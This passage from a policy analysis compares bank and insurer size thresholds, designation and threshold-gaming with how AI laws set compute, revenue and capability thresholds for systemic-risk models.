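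This difference between banking and insurance is reasonable. Depositors can empty a bank in a day, as they nearly did at Silicon Valley Bank, so the failure of one large bank can spread quickly. People with life insurance usually can't withdraw their money that fast, or they lose some of it if they do. The greater danger in insurance is that many insurers make the same bad investment, which a list of nine companies would not prevent.

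### How firms respond to thresholds

A size threshold gives firms just below it a reason to stop growing. Labonte and Perkins give the example of a bank with $9.9 billion in assets that would lend more if extra rules didn't apply at $10 billion. At the end of 2020, they counted 160 American banks within 5% below one of the main thresholds and 128 within 5% above.

This is weak evidence that banks limit their growth to stay below the thresholds. If each of the 288 banks were equally likely to be on either side of a threshold, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Small banks also outnumber large ones, so one would expect slightly more banks below a threshold than above it even if no bank responded to the rules. Labonte and Perkins say the thresholds are not the only possible explanation.

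Other banks cross the threshold by a wide margin. Labonte and Perkins cite research suggesting that banks near a threshold prefer to merge, because a bank that must pay for compliance anyway can spread the cost over a much larger business. A rule meant to limit the danger from large banks may therefore help create more of them. One remedy is to add a second condition, so that a bank above $10 billion could remain exempt if, for example, it did little trading and had plenty of capital.

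GE Capital is the clearest case of a company losing its designation by shrinking. By the time the Oversight Council removed the designation in 2016, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, reduced its reliance on short-term funding and weakened its links with large financial firms. Its parent company, General Electric, also had commercial reasons for wanting a smaller finance business, so designation was only part of the cause. MetLife cited the burden of designation when it announced plans in 2016 to separate much of its American retail business.

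A rule does some good if a company becomes less dangerous in order to escape it, so shrinking isn't necessarily evasion. The benefit is smaller if the risk moves elsewhere. For example, Wells Fargo, which is on the Basel list, bought about $30 billion of GE Capital's loans and leases. By contrast, the bank that stays at $9.9 billion gives up useful lending without becoming noticeably safer.

Banks can also game their scores. The American version of the Basel calculation uses figures from 31 December, so a bank can lower its score by reducing some of its business for a few days around then. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year to discourage this.

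### How far the comparison with AI goes

A bank's size, like training compute or a developer's revenue, is easy to measure and correlated with several features that regulators care about. Labonte and Perkins add that large banks can better afford to comply, since hiring one more accountant is a heavy burden for a bank with 20 employees. American states use AI developers' revenue for a similar reason. But size is more closely related to harm in finance than compute is in AI, because a failed bank that owes twice as much can cost its creditors twice as much.

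A risky financial activity corresponds roughly to a dangerous capability. Both are particular sources of harm, and both can occur in small organisations. However, regulators can often find an activity in a company's accounts, while testers have to elicit a capability from a model. A capability may also matter because of what the model's users choose to do, whereas a bank chooses its own activities.

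Links between financial firms have only a partial counterpart in AI. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that research on finance concentrates on interactions, while the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by the capabilities of individual models. The paper describes two ways AI failures could spread. Hundreds of applications may depend on one model and inherit its errors, or separate models may fail together because developers trained them on similar data. The paper also cites work by Keller and colleagues and by Kutterer, who compared the Act with financial regulation and found that the Act's idea of risk still focuses below the level of the whole system.

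For such failures, regulators could borrow two of the Basel categories and ask how many hospitals, banks or public services rely on a model, and how quickly those users could switch to another. User numbers alone would not measure either. But these measures, like user numbers, would be of little use against weapons or cyberattacks.

The Basel method of averaging would also be a mistake for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a regulator scored models from 0 to 100 on five dangers and set the cutoff at an average of 50. A model that scored 95 in biology and 20 in the other four would average 35 and would not be covered. The old liquidity trigger for banks is a better pattern because it covered any bank that passed either the size threshold or the foreign exposure threshold. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same "either" rule for AI audits. The state laws impose their full duties only on developers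 with both high compute and high revenue, so a dangerous developer that meets only one of those conditions is exempt from the full duties.

The EU could face the same problems as the Oversight Council, because it relies on designation to cover dangerous general-purpose models below its compute threshold. The Commission has to justify each of these designations itself, as the Oversight Council did with MetLife. Detailed criteria would make a designation easier to defend, provided the Commission followed them, and regular reviews of possible candidates would make the Commission less likely to leave the power unused.

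SVB's growth also shows the risk of long transition periods. The bank tripled in size in two years, and some of the stricter rules had not taken effect when it failed. AI developers can improve a model's dangerous skills within months, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a similar delay could outlast the period when the safeguards were most needed.
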